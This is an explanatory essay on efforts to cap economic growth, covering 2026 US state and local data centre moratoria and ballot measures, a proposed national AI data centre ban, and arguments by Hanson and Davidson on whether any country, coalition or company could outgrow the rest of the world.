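American lawmakers recently became much less eager to attract data centres. *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge* (Bernard, 2026) found that 32% of the bills its author had collected by the summer of 2025 offered or increased incentives, compared with 11% of those he reviewed from the 2026 sessions. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reports that by August 2026, most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction.

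New York went further in July 2026 with the first statewide pause. Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) reports that the state has stopped issuing discretionary environmental permits for data centres that can use 50 megawatts or more. The pause lasts until officials finish a review, which the governor expects to take about a year. It doesn't affect applications that were complete before it began or projects that need only local permits. The legislature had passed a stricter bill with a threshold of 20 megawatts, but the governor did not sign it. Dalban (2026) reports in *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far Enough* that a bill with strict rules for data centres was on its way to her desk in early December.

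New York's pause restrains anyone who needs a state permit for a large new data centre, however many they already own. It doesn't restrict the more than 130 existing ones, whose owners may even profit from having fewer new competitors. In Maine, legislators approved a statewide moratorium earlier in the year, but Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026) notes that it never took effect.

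Voters have been even less friendly to data centres. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that all but one of the 41 local measures on the ballot on 3 November 2026 went against the industry. Four Ohio communities banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, and five others banned all data centres. In Wisconsin, voters passed a measure requiring their approval for any development costing more than $450 million. Such rules restrain every builder, or every builder of large projects, in a community, but a company can often build in the next county instead.

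A national ban would close that loophole. In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed halting construction of AI data centres until the country has strong safeguards. According to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from Sanders's Senate office, the bill would also ban exports of AI computing equipment to countries without similar safeguards, using control of an input to put pressure on outsiders. The House version also covers the expansion of existing data centres, according to *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from her House office. It would therefore restrain the largest owners as well as newcomers, though the owners would keep what they already have.

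Even a complete ban on building wouldn't stop pure reinvestors from gaining share. They could still buy existing data centres from owners who want to spend, or invest in something else.

### Can anyone hold competition down?

In *Long Views Are Competitive*, Robin Hanson argues that competition matters more the further ahead one looks. He thinks people who plan for the distant future are wrong to assume that they can control competition. A firm with slightly higher costs than its rivals will probably survive the next year but is much less likely to survive for decades. The same reasoning applies to caps on growth. A cap with a 2% chance of collapsing each year has only a 13% chance of lasting a century.

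A commenter on Hanson's post offers a counterexample. Since 1945, the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council have mostly prevented wars of conquest, so weak states that stronger ones would once have absorbed now survive. But Russia, one of the five, invaded Ukraine in 2022. A cap is weakest against a member that the others can't punish without serious harm to themselves. Hanson expects successful competitors to cooperate in some ways, so his argument doesn't rule out a coalition that restrains its members and still outcompetes everyone else.

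Tom Davidson considers how one country might escape all restraint in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). After full automation, a country can use its output to build more AI systems and robots, which produce more output, so growth may speed up as an economy gets bigger. Suppose two economies that don't trade start with 60% and 40% of world output, and each one's growth rate is proportional to its size. If the larger grows by 6% a year at first and the smaller by 4%, the larger has 86% of world output after 15 years, even if it reinvests no larger a share of its income than the smaller does.

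Trade affects who can outgrow the rest of the world. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the other countries could outgrow it by trading among themselves. A country or bloc that produces more than half could outgrow the others, and the United States and its allies already produce that much. Such a country or bloc would have to accept a temporary loss, because no country can make advanced chips alone without a large drop in productivity.

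Davidson's argument can also favour the coalition that wants a cap. A coalition with 90% of wealth could drop its cap and outgrow a rebel that started with 10%, so its threat to resume growth is a strong deterrent, as long as it acts early.

His main reason for doubt is that countries that are behind can copy what the leader invents. He thinks the leader could pull away only through a large, coordinated effort to stop the copying. But copying wouldn't help a coalition that kept its cap, because the coalition would have the outsider's technology but not enough new machines.

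Davidson also mentions a reason countries might prefer that none of them outgrows the others. If 51 of 100 equal owners formed a bloc and left the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. Owners who foresee this may prefer a cap to joining the first bloc. He thinks a shared ideology or a believable promise never to split could overcome that fear.

AI might make such promises easier to keep. Trammell and Patel hope, though not very confidently, that it will detect cheating sooner and commit governments to punishments they would otherwise abandon. In the sanctions example, a coalition that waited six years would have to give up a quarter of its wealth each year, and most governments would back down. The outsider might never break the cap if it knew the coalition couldn't back down. But automatic punishment would be dangerous if the monitoring system made a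 mistake, and AI could also help cheats hide.

### When large owners write the rules

A cap gives the owners it restrains a strong reason to change it. Suppose an owner with $10 trillion could grow by 20% a year, but a cap limits it to 5%. Removing the cap would be worth $1.5 trillion to the owner in the first year alone, so the owner could profitably spend $100 billion on lobbying.

Davidson describes how a company might use such influence to outgrow the rest of the world. It would first gain a monopoly on the most advanced AI, perhaps by lobbying for favourable regulation. It would then build factories while fighting antitrust cases in court and making the government dependent on its services. If it started with $1 trillion of physical capital and doubled it every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months, more than the roughly $400 trillion he estimates for the rest of the world.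 He considers this plausible but unlikely, partly because he expects that soon after full automation, capital will take about a year to double.

A large owner may also support a cap that restrains everyone. If a company owns 40% of all data centres and the government bans new ones, no rival can overtake it by building. Rules that exempt existing facilities have this effect even if nobody intended it.

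The side with more money doesn't always win, as the November votes on data centres show. But a town's vote binds only that town, and a large owner can invest elsewhere. Only national governments acting together could cap the owner's growth everywhere, and the owner would gain from persuading just one of them to stay out.
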